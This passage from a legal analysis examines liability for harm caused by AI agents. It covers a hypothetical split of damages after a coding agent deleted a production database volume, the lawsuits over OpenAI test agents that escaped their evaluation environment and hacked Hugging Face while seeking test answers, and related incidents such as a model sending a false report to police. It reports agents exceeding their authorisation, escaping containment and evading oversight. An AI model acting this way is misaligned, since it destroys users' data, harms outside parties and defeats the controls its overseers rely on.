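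*Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened that tradition. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, along with Google, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. At this early stage, the judge assumed Garcia's allegations were true. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, writing on Mondaq, the case then settled before the court reached the merits, and by February 2026 courts had not adopted any general theory of duty or defect for AI.

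Californian judges disagree with one another. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes several cases about social media apps:

- In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge dismissed the product claims because nobody can touch a platform and everyone uses it differently. In March 2026, the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent.
- In *Neville v. Snap*, which concerned fentanyl sales through Snapchat, the judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed.
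- In a large group of federal cases, the judge declined to classify whole platforms and looked at each feature separately. Some features were similar enough to physical products to count.

SCOCAblog argues for treating platform features as products, because a company designs them once and distributes them to millions of people. This argument is stronger for Cursor, because customers install it as a program on their computers and a missing approval step is a feature of its design. Free speech arguments also matter less here, because the agent was sending a command to a computer rather than communicating an idea to a reader.

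More rulings are likely soon. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In Florida, OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 university shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would make AI developers strictly liable, even if they had taken all possible care (Leake Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*).

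### Design defects and warnings

If Cursor is a product, Elena can use either of California's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits familiar products such as toasters better than coding agents, because jurors have no everyday experience of what happens when an agent encounters a credential error.

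The risk–benefit test is more promising for Elena. She would point to a safer design, such as software that holds every destructive command until a person approves it. The court would weigh the harm that design would prevent against its cost and inconvenience. In California, once a claimant shows that the product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

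Cursor would reply that programmers buy agents to avoid approving every step, and that its software cannot recognise every dangerous web request. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but a command containing "volumeDelete" does not seem hard to recognise. If Cursor was designed to ask for approval and PocketOS had switched the requests off, the design seems much easier to defend. PocketOS's settings therefore matter as much here as in the contract claim.

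A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn users of a risk. Cursor warns in its terms about data loss from automatic execution. California law also doesn't require warnings about dangers that professional users should already know, and a software company like PocketOS should know that a coding agent can delete data. Elena's best response would be to cite the "Destructive Guardrails" that Crane found in Cursor's documentation, since a promise of protection can undo the effect of a warning. She would still have to show that a clearer warning would have changed what PocketOS did.

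### When a model provider is liable for a component

Anthropic did not make the finished product, so a claim against it would depend on the rules for component suppliers. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and its defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

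The *Garcia* ruling gives some idea of what substantial participation means. The judge held that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if, as Garcia alleged, it had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied cloud computing adapted to the developer's needs, without which the app could not exist. It wasn't enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public.

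If Anthropic sold Cursor the same model through the same API as it sold everyone else, Elena would have trouble proving substantial participation. The *Garcia* judge cited an earlier case in which even designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough. Elena's claim would be stronger if Anthropic's engineers had helped decide when Cursor's agent could act without approval, or had trained a special version of the model for it.

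Without such involvement, Elena has to prove that Claude Opus 4.6 was defective. One bad guess about a volume is not enough, because no model is free of errors and Cursor could have designed its product to catch them. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the model regularly used credentials without permission and that a feasible change in training would have prevented this. Probably only Anthropic has most of that evidence, though American courts let claimants demand far more documents from an opponent than German courts do.

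Elena's claim against Anthropic is therefore her weakest. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees important gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

### When the agent takes an unexpected route

Each company would say that it could not have foreseen such a roundabout response to a login problem.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) writes that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will choose. If courts required foresight of the exact mechanism, he argues, causation would become a legal fiction that they applied after the event. Some scholars avoid this problem by asking only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this approach can establish a duty of care but finds it little help in dividing fault among several companies.

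American courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. An intervening event relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, as a *superseding cause*, only if it was so extraordinary that the wrongdoer could not reasonably have expected it. An agent deleting the wrong data is hardly that unexpected, since PocketOS had rules against destructive commands and Cursor advertised protection against them. California's AB 316 also bars companies from defending themselves merely by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

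Another person's mistake doesn't automatically end liability either. Cursor could blame PocketOS for leaving the token in a file, but programmers often do this, and a company that sells coding agents should expect it. PocketOS's mistake would usually reduce Cursor's share of the fault, not remove it.

Elena's injury is a less direct result of the deletion than the lost data is. PocketOS sold software for managing vehicles, so it could foresee that losing a note about worn brakes might lead to a driver being injured. Cursor knows that its customers write software for many kinds of businesses, some of them dangerous, but a court could still find a car crash in Sacramento too remote for Cursor to be liable. Anthropic has a stronger argument that the crash was too remote, because its model has even more uses.

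### Why lost income is harder to recover than the cost of a broken leg

Elena's injury brings her within the general duty of care. The rental firms have a more basic problem, because their lost income is pure economic loss and the *economic loss rule* bars most negligence claims for that.

California's main exception comes from *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979). A county hired a contractor to renovate the heating and air conditioning in a restaurant it leased to J'Aire. The contractor took too long and the restaurant lost business. J'Aire had no contract with the contractor, but the California Supreme Court let it sue for the lost profits because the two had a "special relationship". The court considered six factors: how far the work was meant to affect J'Aire, how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it was, how closely it was connected with the contractor's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct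 was, and whether liability would prevent future harm.

The rental firms look a bit like the restaurant, since they depended on systems that someone else had arranged. But the court later made clear that the exception is narrow. A gas leak that began in Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, and seven local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. Cuéllar recounts in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* that a local contractor's business had fallen by 25%, but none of the named businesses alleged injury or property damage.

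The trial judge let them sue, reasoning that companies should face the full cost of the accidents they cause. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that such claims need a transaction involving the claimant's interests (Locke Lord, 2017). The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims in 2019. Justice Cuéllar wrote that claims based on mere proximity to an industrial accident would create "intractable line-drawing problems". If the camera shop could claim, so could its suppliers, their employees and the cafés where those employees ate. Claimants can still sue if they have a special relationship with the defendant, for example because a transaction was meant to benefit them, according to Courthouse News.

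The rental firms can answer the concern about drawing lines well, because a court could identify them from PocketOS's customer list and would not need to set a cutoff such as distance from the leak. But they would still have to show that the contract between PocketOS and the defendant was meant to affect them. Cursor sold PocketOS a coding tool, and any benefit to the rental firms was incidental. Anthropic was one step further removed. Railway's service kept the rental firms' bookings online, so its position is closer to *J'Aire*, although Railway would dispute that it owed them a duty of care.

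When the two sides have a contract, *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022) creates a different obstacle. A homeowner who lost his house accused his bank of carelessly handling his requests to change his loan terms. The California Supreme Court held that he could not sue for negligence over purely financial losses that arose from the loan contract. Under that rule, the rental firms would generally be left with contract claims against PocketOS, and PocketOS with contract claims against Cursor and Railway. The liability caps in those contracts would apply.

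PocketOS could avoid the rule if it proved fraud. It would have to show that Cursor knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about its protections, and that PocketOS relied on it. The Daily WTF reads Cursor's documentation as an exaggerated description of a feature that exists, which would probably not be enough to prove fraud.

The table gives the likely position of each claimant in negligence or product liability, assuming that deleted data does not count as damaged property.

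| Defendant | Elena, broken leg | A rental firm, lost income | PocketOS, its own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Strong negligence claim | Contract claim only | – |
| Cursor | Arguable negligence claim; product claim if software is a product | Probably no claim | Contract claim only, unless it proves fraud |
| Anthropic | Weak unless the model was defective or Anthropic helped to integrate it | Almost certainly no claim | Probably no claim |
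| Railway | Depends on its duty of care | Depends on its duty of care; closest to *J'Aire* | Contract claim only |

Calling Cursor a product would not help the rental firms, because strict product liability in California also requires an injury or damage to property other than the product itself.

### Whether deleted bookings are property

If the deletion damaged the rental firms' property, the economic loss rule would no longer bar their claims. They could seek to recover for the damage and for income they lost as a result.

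The rental firms could compare themselves with earlier claimants who succeeded. Locke Lord notes that the Court of Appeal in the gas case found a "common element" in several such cases, the physical destruction of property that the claimants needed to earn a living. A rental firm cannot do much business without its bookings, but it would have difficulty showing that losing them counts as physical destruction.

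Courts have disagreed about whether losing data counts as physical loss or damage, often in insurance disputes. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a firm lost its database after a mistake during an update. A California appeals court held that this was not a "direct physical loss" under the firm's insurance policy, because information has no material existence. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge in Arizona reached nearly the opposite result, treating the loss of a computer system's data and functions as physical damage. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles what counts as property in a negligence claim.

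New York's highest court was more willing to protect data itself. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), it let a man sue an insurance company for *conversion* (the civil wrong of taking or interfering with someone else's property) after the company cut off his access to his electronic records. The court saw no good reason to treat electronic records differently from paper ones. But conversion requires a deliberate exercise of control over property, and neither PocketOS nor Cursor deliberately deleted any bookings.

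The rental firms would also have difficulty showing that their own property was damaged. The disks belonged to Railway or its suppliers, PocketOS controlled the database, and each firm could claim only its own records within it. Railway restored the data, so the firms would be claiming for losing the use of their records for a weekend. Tort law compensates people for losing the use of damaged property, such as a van under repair, but a California court would first have to decide that the bookings were property and that deleting them damaged it physically. After *Ward General*, the firms would probably lose on this point. The distinction between electronic and paper records seems arbitrary, because if a PocketOS employee had carelessly burned a firm's paper ledger, that would clearly be damage to the firm's property.

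### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao offers a more systematic way to decide who was responsible for the agent's choice. He borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied how people make and share plans, and looks for the moment when the agent's actions departed from what the human had authorised. He distinguishes three relationships:

- **Tool use.** The person controls each step and decides what to do with the result. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
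- **Collaborative planning.** Sometimes the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. In other cases the agent gives advice and the person carries it out, as with professional advice.
- **Autonomous drift.** The agent changes its own aims or acts without checking with the person. Yao compares this to a *frolic*, when an employee abandons the job to do something else and the employer stops being liable for it. The developer would then be strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift.

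One of Yao's examples is an agent whose user wanted a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Yao classifies this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a way to reach the user's goal, though the user had not authorised it. He would look first to the companies that let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation.

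Courts would classify the harmful step by using the *interaction log* to answer four questions. This log is a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's output, its tool calls and any approvals. The answers below rely on Crane's account because Cursor's logs are not public.

| Question | Evidence from PocketOS | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | PocketOS gave the agent a routine task in staging | Yes |
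| Do the agent's stated aims or tool calls link that goal to the harmful step? | It hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume | Apparently yes |
| Was the step within the agent's permissions? | The token allowed it, but PocketOS had not authorised it | No |
| Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | The deletion was irreversible through the API and affected other firms | Yes, if Cursor did not ask for approval |

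Under Yao's rule, these answers point to collaborative planning, because the agent was still pursuing PocketOS's goal by unauthorised means. But his general definition of drift includes starting unvetted tool calls without asking the user, which also describes the deletion. He partly resolves this conflict by saying that a high-risk step creates a duty to confirm but does not by itself decide the category. A claimant suing Cursor would still argue for drift, since it leads to strict liability.

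The comparison with a frolic is doubtful here. An employee on a frolic pursues a purpose of their own, such as driving the company's van to visit a friend. The coding agent was trying to finish its task but did it very badly, and an employer is normally liable for the harm when an employee does the job badly. Even a frolic ends only the employer's liability for the employee's fault, so PocketOS would remain liable for its own carelessness with the token.

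The framework also helps less in dividing fault between Cursor and PocketOS. For collaborative planning, Yao would place liability on the "developer or deployer" that gave the agent too much freedom, rather than automatically on the user, but PocketOS was both user and deployer. It chose only the goal, which counts in its favour, but it also left the token where the agent could find it. A court would have to make the ordinary comparison of what each company knew and could have prevented.

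The logs Yao insists on would make that comparison much easier, because they could settle the open questions about approvals and automatic execution. If the company responsible for logging kept poor records, he would let courts draw conclusions against it or shift the burden of proof. This would stop Cursor from benefiting from a gap in its own logs. Railway's records would still be needed to show what the token could do.

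He also proposes a standard of care for developers. A "reasonable agent" would ask before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep secure logs. If Cursor deleted a volume without asking, it would fail the first requirement. If PocketOS chose automatic execution, that choice would increase its own share of the fault but would not authorize everything Cursor's agent did. Yao acknowledges that no one has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them.

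### Splitting a $200,000 loss

When a jury finds several companies at fault, it usually assigns each a percentage of the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had Autopilot on, and 33% to Tesla. Haykel describes it as the first American jury verdict against a carmaker over an Autopilot crash. Florida generally uses *several liability*, under which each defendant owes only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

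Suppose Elena's broken leg costs her $140,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $60,000 for pain and suffering, a total of $200,000. She sues everyone who could be responsible, including the rental firm, which relied on the software instead of locking away the keys to a dangerous car. Assume, generously, that she proves fault against all of them and that the jury assigns the percentages below. PocketOS is bankrupt and has no insurance.

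| Defendant | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Finally bears under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (insolvent) | 40% | $0 of its $80,000 | $0 |
| Cursor | 30% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Rental firm | 12% | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Railway | 12% | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| Anthropic | 6% | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| **Elena receives** | | **$120,000** | **$200,000** |

Under several liability, Elena bears the loss of PocketOS's unpaid $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the solvent companies cover it. If they divide it in proportion to their fault, as in the last column, Cursor pays another $40,000 because it has half of their combined 60% of the fault.

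California combines the two systems in negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Elena would collect the full $140,000 for her bills and wages, plus 60% of the $60,000, for a total of $176,000. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole amount only if it is more than 50% responsible. None of these companies is, so she would get $120,000.

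A claimant's own fault can also reduce or bar recovery. Suppose PocketOS somehow overcame the economic loss rule and sued Cursor in tort for its $40,000, and the jury found PocketOS 60% responsible and Cursor 40%. In California, the award would be reduced to $16,000. In Texas, where Cursor's terms now require customers to sue, PocketOS would get nothing, because a claimant who is more than 50% responsible cannot recover.

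These rules affect whom Elena's lawyer chooses to sue. Under several liability, winning a difficult case against Anthropic would get her only its 6% share, $12,000, which is probably less than the expert witnesses would cost. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $200,000 from Anthropic, which could then try to recover the others' shares from them.

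## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, built the agents and set them to work, so it was the model provider, agent developer and deployer. Hugging Face was both the outside service and the victim. This mostly removes the main difficulty in Elena's case, which was dividing the blame among several companies. But the law against hacking depends on what a person knew or intended, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

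### The intrusion and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, when the agents escaped the test environment. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) dates the escape to 9 July and the breach of Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July. A later complaint alleges that agents had already reached the internet by 26 May, which is relevant to what OpenAI knew.

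California's attorney general says about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications.

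Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat was over and the FBI had received an alert. KQED pointed out that California's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

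Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations during similar tests, and blamed a misconfiguration. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Without such disclosures, some victims would never learn that they had a claim.

### Why the federal hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access. One of its basic offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Courts disagree about what counts as unauthorised access when a customer has let an agent in, but no customer had let these agents into Hugging Face. Proving that the access was intentional would be difficult, because a company's intent normally comes from its employees, and the public record does not show that any employee chose Hugging Face as a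 target.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a claimant could get around this by using a clause that covers recklessly causing damage. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with safeguards disabled and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. But the clause applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage. Switching off the safeguards may show recklessness, but a claimant still has to prove intentional access.

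The two precedents they cite leave the same gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across a network and did damage without his further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. Both cases suggest that defendants can be held responsible for damage that was automated and unintended. But both defendants intended the access, since Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the cars.

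A claimant could also rely on *wilful blindness*, which courts can treat as knowledge. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech* (2011) that it requires a defendant to have believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) says intent is hardest to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated, but that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the result.

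There is some evidence that OpenAI had warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the first complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. If someone at OpenAI then thought another escape was likely and chose not to look for one, that might be wilful blindness, but if the staff believed they had fixed the problem, it was at most carelessness.

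The complaint cites a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". An employee's knowledge can count as the employer's, but American agency law treats software as an instrument, so it is doubtful that an AI agent's "knowledge" counts as OpenAI's. This reasoning is still more useful as evidence than the confession Crane obtained from his agent, because the agents produced it while they were working, and it shows what OpenAI could have learned by reading it in time.

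President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs prosecutors to prioritise CFAA cases that involve AI. Alston & Bird note that the order does not widen the Act's offences.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face could bring its own civil case. The table shows the main routes under federal and California law.

| Route | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main difficulty |
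|---|---|---|
| Civil claim under the CFAA | A CFAA violation and, in the usual case, at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Intentional access |
| California Penal Code, section 502 | OpenAI knowingly accessed its systems, or caused access to them, without permission | Knowledge, though OpenAI need not have done the accessing itself |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed it reasonable care, failed to take it and caused the harm | The economic loss rule, unless the court finds damage to property |
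| Trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property) | An intentional interference that damaged or impaired its computers | Intent, and proof that the computers worked less well |

The two computer-crime statutes cover purely financial losses, so claims under them avoid the rule that would probably defeat a negligence claim by PocketOS's rental firms. Section 502 expressly covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. It also lets the owner of *data* sue, so the customers whose five datasets the agents accessed could bring a claim if they suffered a loss.

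The CFAA, however, excludes civil claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not base a hacking claim only on the argument that OpenAI had designed its agents badly.

Section 502 is the better fit because "causes to be accessed" describes quite well what a company does when it starts an agent. OpenAI's best defense is that the section requires a person to act "knowingly". The company could add that section 502 makes parents liable in civil claims for what their children do but has no similar rule for software.

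Hugging Face has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the group that sued first, attributes this to unspecified "structural reasons". As a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face may have commercial reasons not to sue a large AI company, but that is speculation.

### The first lawsuit and who may bring it

Whitmer's group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. CNBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

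LASST does not own the computers or the data, so it cannot sue directly under section 502. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so lets a claimant base a suit on a violation of another law. A private claimant must itself have lost money or property, and LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the hack.

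The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association had diverted staff to oppose an insurer's policy. Such work counts only if it is more than preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that the group was founded to deal with dangerous technology, so briefing people about it was part of its ordinary work. If the court agrees, it could dismiss the case without deciding who is responsible for an agent.

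LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also argues that OpenAI unfairly makes outsiders bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. This argument does not depend on section 502, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" practices as well as unlawful ones.

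LASST is seeking an injunction and its legal fees, not damages. The main order it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. OpenAI might not violate that order if its agents unexpectedly escaped again, although it would be harder to claim surprise a second time. An order requiring specific safeguards in testing would do more to prevent another hack.

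OpenAI called the hack a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". It has not publicly explained which parts of the legal argument it rejects.

### The law against blaming the AI

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. It therefore cites California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which was passed as AB 316 and has applied since 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

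California's legislature acted before the argument had become a real problem. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had succeeded with it. Its example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

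TechNet, an association of technology executives, warned that the bill would create strict liability. Lawmakers responded in September 2025 by clarifying which defences remain, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The law firm Baker Botts therefore concludes that the section does not create strict liability.

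OpenAI could use all three. It could argue that LASST caused its own loss by choosing to spend staff time on the hack. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do. This second argument comes close to the plainly barred defence that the agents decided to do it themselves, so a court will have to separate the two. Evidence that careful developers had no reason to expect this kind of harm should be allowed, but OpenAI would find it hard to call hacking unexpected in a test designed to measure it. Finally, OpenAI could argue that others were at fault by pointing to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security.

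The section removes a defence but leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged, so LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. A state law like this also cannot change what a claimant must prove under the federal CFAA.

OpenAI could also argue that the section does not apply to LASST's lawsuit, because it covers cases where an AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, while LASST lost only working hours. LASST will say that the agents caused this loss and that it counts as harm, but the section would fit a lawsuit by Hugging Face much better.

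### Whether weak security would reduce the compensation

In a negligence case, California's rule on shared fault would reduce Hugging Face's compensation if its own security was careless. Hugging Face would not be at fault for failing to fix a flaw that nobody knew about, but it would be if it had left a working password where outsiders could read it, much as PocketOS was careless to leave its token in a readable file. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, which counts in its favour.

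The answer changes if OpenAI acted knowingly or intentionally, because California courts generally do not reduce damages for a victim's carelessness when the defendant caused the harm deliberately. The CFAA also has no rule that reduces damages for weak security, but it limits recoverable loss to reasonable costs, such as investigating an attack and restoring systems to their earlier condition.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the hack cost Hugging Face $2 million: $600,000 for the investigation, $900,000 for restoring its systems, and $500,000 for better security than it had before. Hugging Face probably could not recover the amount spent on better security, which leaves $1.5 million. Under the CFAA, it could recover all of that. In negligence, it would receive $1.2 million if the economic loss rule did not bar the claim and a jury found it 20% at fault. Proving intent would therefore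 bring Hugging Face $300,000 more. But if it relied on intent alone and failed to prove it, it would get nothing, so its lawyers would presumably plead both claims.

None of the lawsuits so far requires a court to make this calculation, because Hugging Face is not a party to any of them and nobody is seeking compensation for its losses.

### California's own lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court. He had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. His case is broader than LASST's because he also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, so it depends less on what anyone at OpenAI knew about Hugging Face. The Unfair Competition Law does not require a public official to show a loss of their own, so the dispute over LASST's staff hours does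 not arise in his case.

In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua reports that he also alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. This could be the most important evidence in the case. If many of the 80 incidents happened before July, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have expected the attack, but if most happened later, they are weak evidence of what it knew at the time.

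He asks for court orders, restitution, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 incidents is one violation, each defendant owes $200,000.
- If each of the 700 agents committed one, each owes $1.75 million.
- If the court instead counts a million Californians who read a misleading safety promise, each owes $2.5 billion.

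The first two sums are trivial for OpenAI. The third would not be, but Bonta would have to show that the promises were misleading and persuade the court to count readers. Penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would receive none of this money.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a community shares. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. OpenAI can reply that lead paint endangered the residents of many homes, whereas a break-in at Hugging Face violated one company's rights. Bonta answers that the hack is one example of a wider risk he wants the court to act on, because a future loss of control could affect any service that relies on a computer or the internet.

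OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also cited its published technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. Pointing to an industry-wide problem is a weak defence, because harm is easier to foresee when other labs already know of the problem. The reply is more relevant to the remedy, since a judge may hesitate to impose detailed testing rules on one company when its competitors run similar tests.

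### The lawsuit against five developers and Anthropic's warning to investors

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LASST and its law firm are among the nonprofits' lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face hack, then describes other incidents, including an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

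This makes the claim harder to win than LASST's. A court can decide whether a particular intrusion violated section 502, but it would have to weigh uncertain future risks, which legislators and regulators are also considering, to decide whether five companies may develop frontier AI as they do now. The incidents also differ, and the opening of the complaint attributes none of them to Google, Meta or SpaceX.

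The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November, in which Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI-related incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite it. The warning is relevant to who bears the loss, because after a large enough accident Anthropic and its insurers might be unable to pay the victims in full. It is not an admission of liability, since a prospectus is supposed to list serious risks, including unlikely ones.

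### The European inquiries

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never planned to test its agents on Hugging Face, but they ended up there. The exemption would also be weaker for any model already on sale in the EU, and Alston & Bird report that OpenAI's tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal prototype.

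| Proceeding | What it could lead to | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LASST against OpenAI | Injunction, legal fees | Filed 29 September; no reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits against five developers | Injunction | Filed 12 November; no reported ruling |
| California against OpenAI | Orders, penalties, restitution, surrender of profits | Filed 16 November; no reported ruling |
| European Commission, on OpenAI and Anthropic | Fines, restrictions on selling models | Questions sent; formal investigations reportedly planned |

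### How much would carry over to four separate companies

LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible because it "is both the developer and deployer" of the AI. At PocketOS, those roles belonged to different companies. Anthropic and Cursor developed the AI and PocketOS used it, so section 1714.46 would stop all three from blaming the agent's autonomy. But the section expressly preserves each company's right to present evidence that the other two, or Railway, were at fault, which is the more useful defence in a chain of companies.

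Because Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent, the section does not stop it from arguing that the agent caused the deletion autonomously, though that argument would not explain why Railway's API had no undo.

A ruling on wilful blindness would also be hard to apply to other cases. OpenAI's staff could collectively know how the models behaved, which safeguards were off and what had gone wrong before. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic might have known that its model sometimes uses credentials it finds, Cursor knew which approvals its software required, and PocketOS knew what was in its files, but each might have known too little to expect a deletion. A court that accepted a wilful blindness argument against OpenAI could therefore reject it against all three companies.

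The cases could still produce a useful ruling on causation. If a California appeals court held that a company "causes" access when it starts an agent that then chooses its own target, claimants could cite that ruling against any company that deploys an agent. A decision by the San Francisco trial court would not bind other judges, and a settlement would leave the question unresolved.

None of the three lawsuits tests what a service must do when an agent uses a customer's valid token. Hugging Face can argue that OpenAI's agents had no right to be in its systems at all, but Railway can't argue this about the program in its case, because that program used its customer's own token.

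## Amazon v. Perplexity and the right to refuse an agent

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that Amazon customers had let into their accounts, even though Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. So far the case has been about whether Amazon can exclude the agent, not about who pays when it buys the wrong thing. But the judges had to decide who "accesses" a website when an agent uses it for a customer, and companies will probably cite their answer in disputes over damage too.

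### How Comet shops in a user's account

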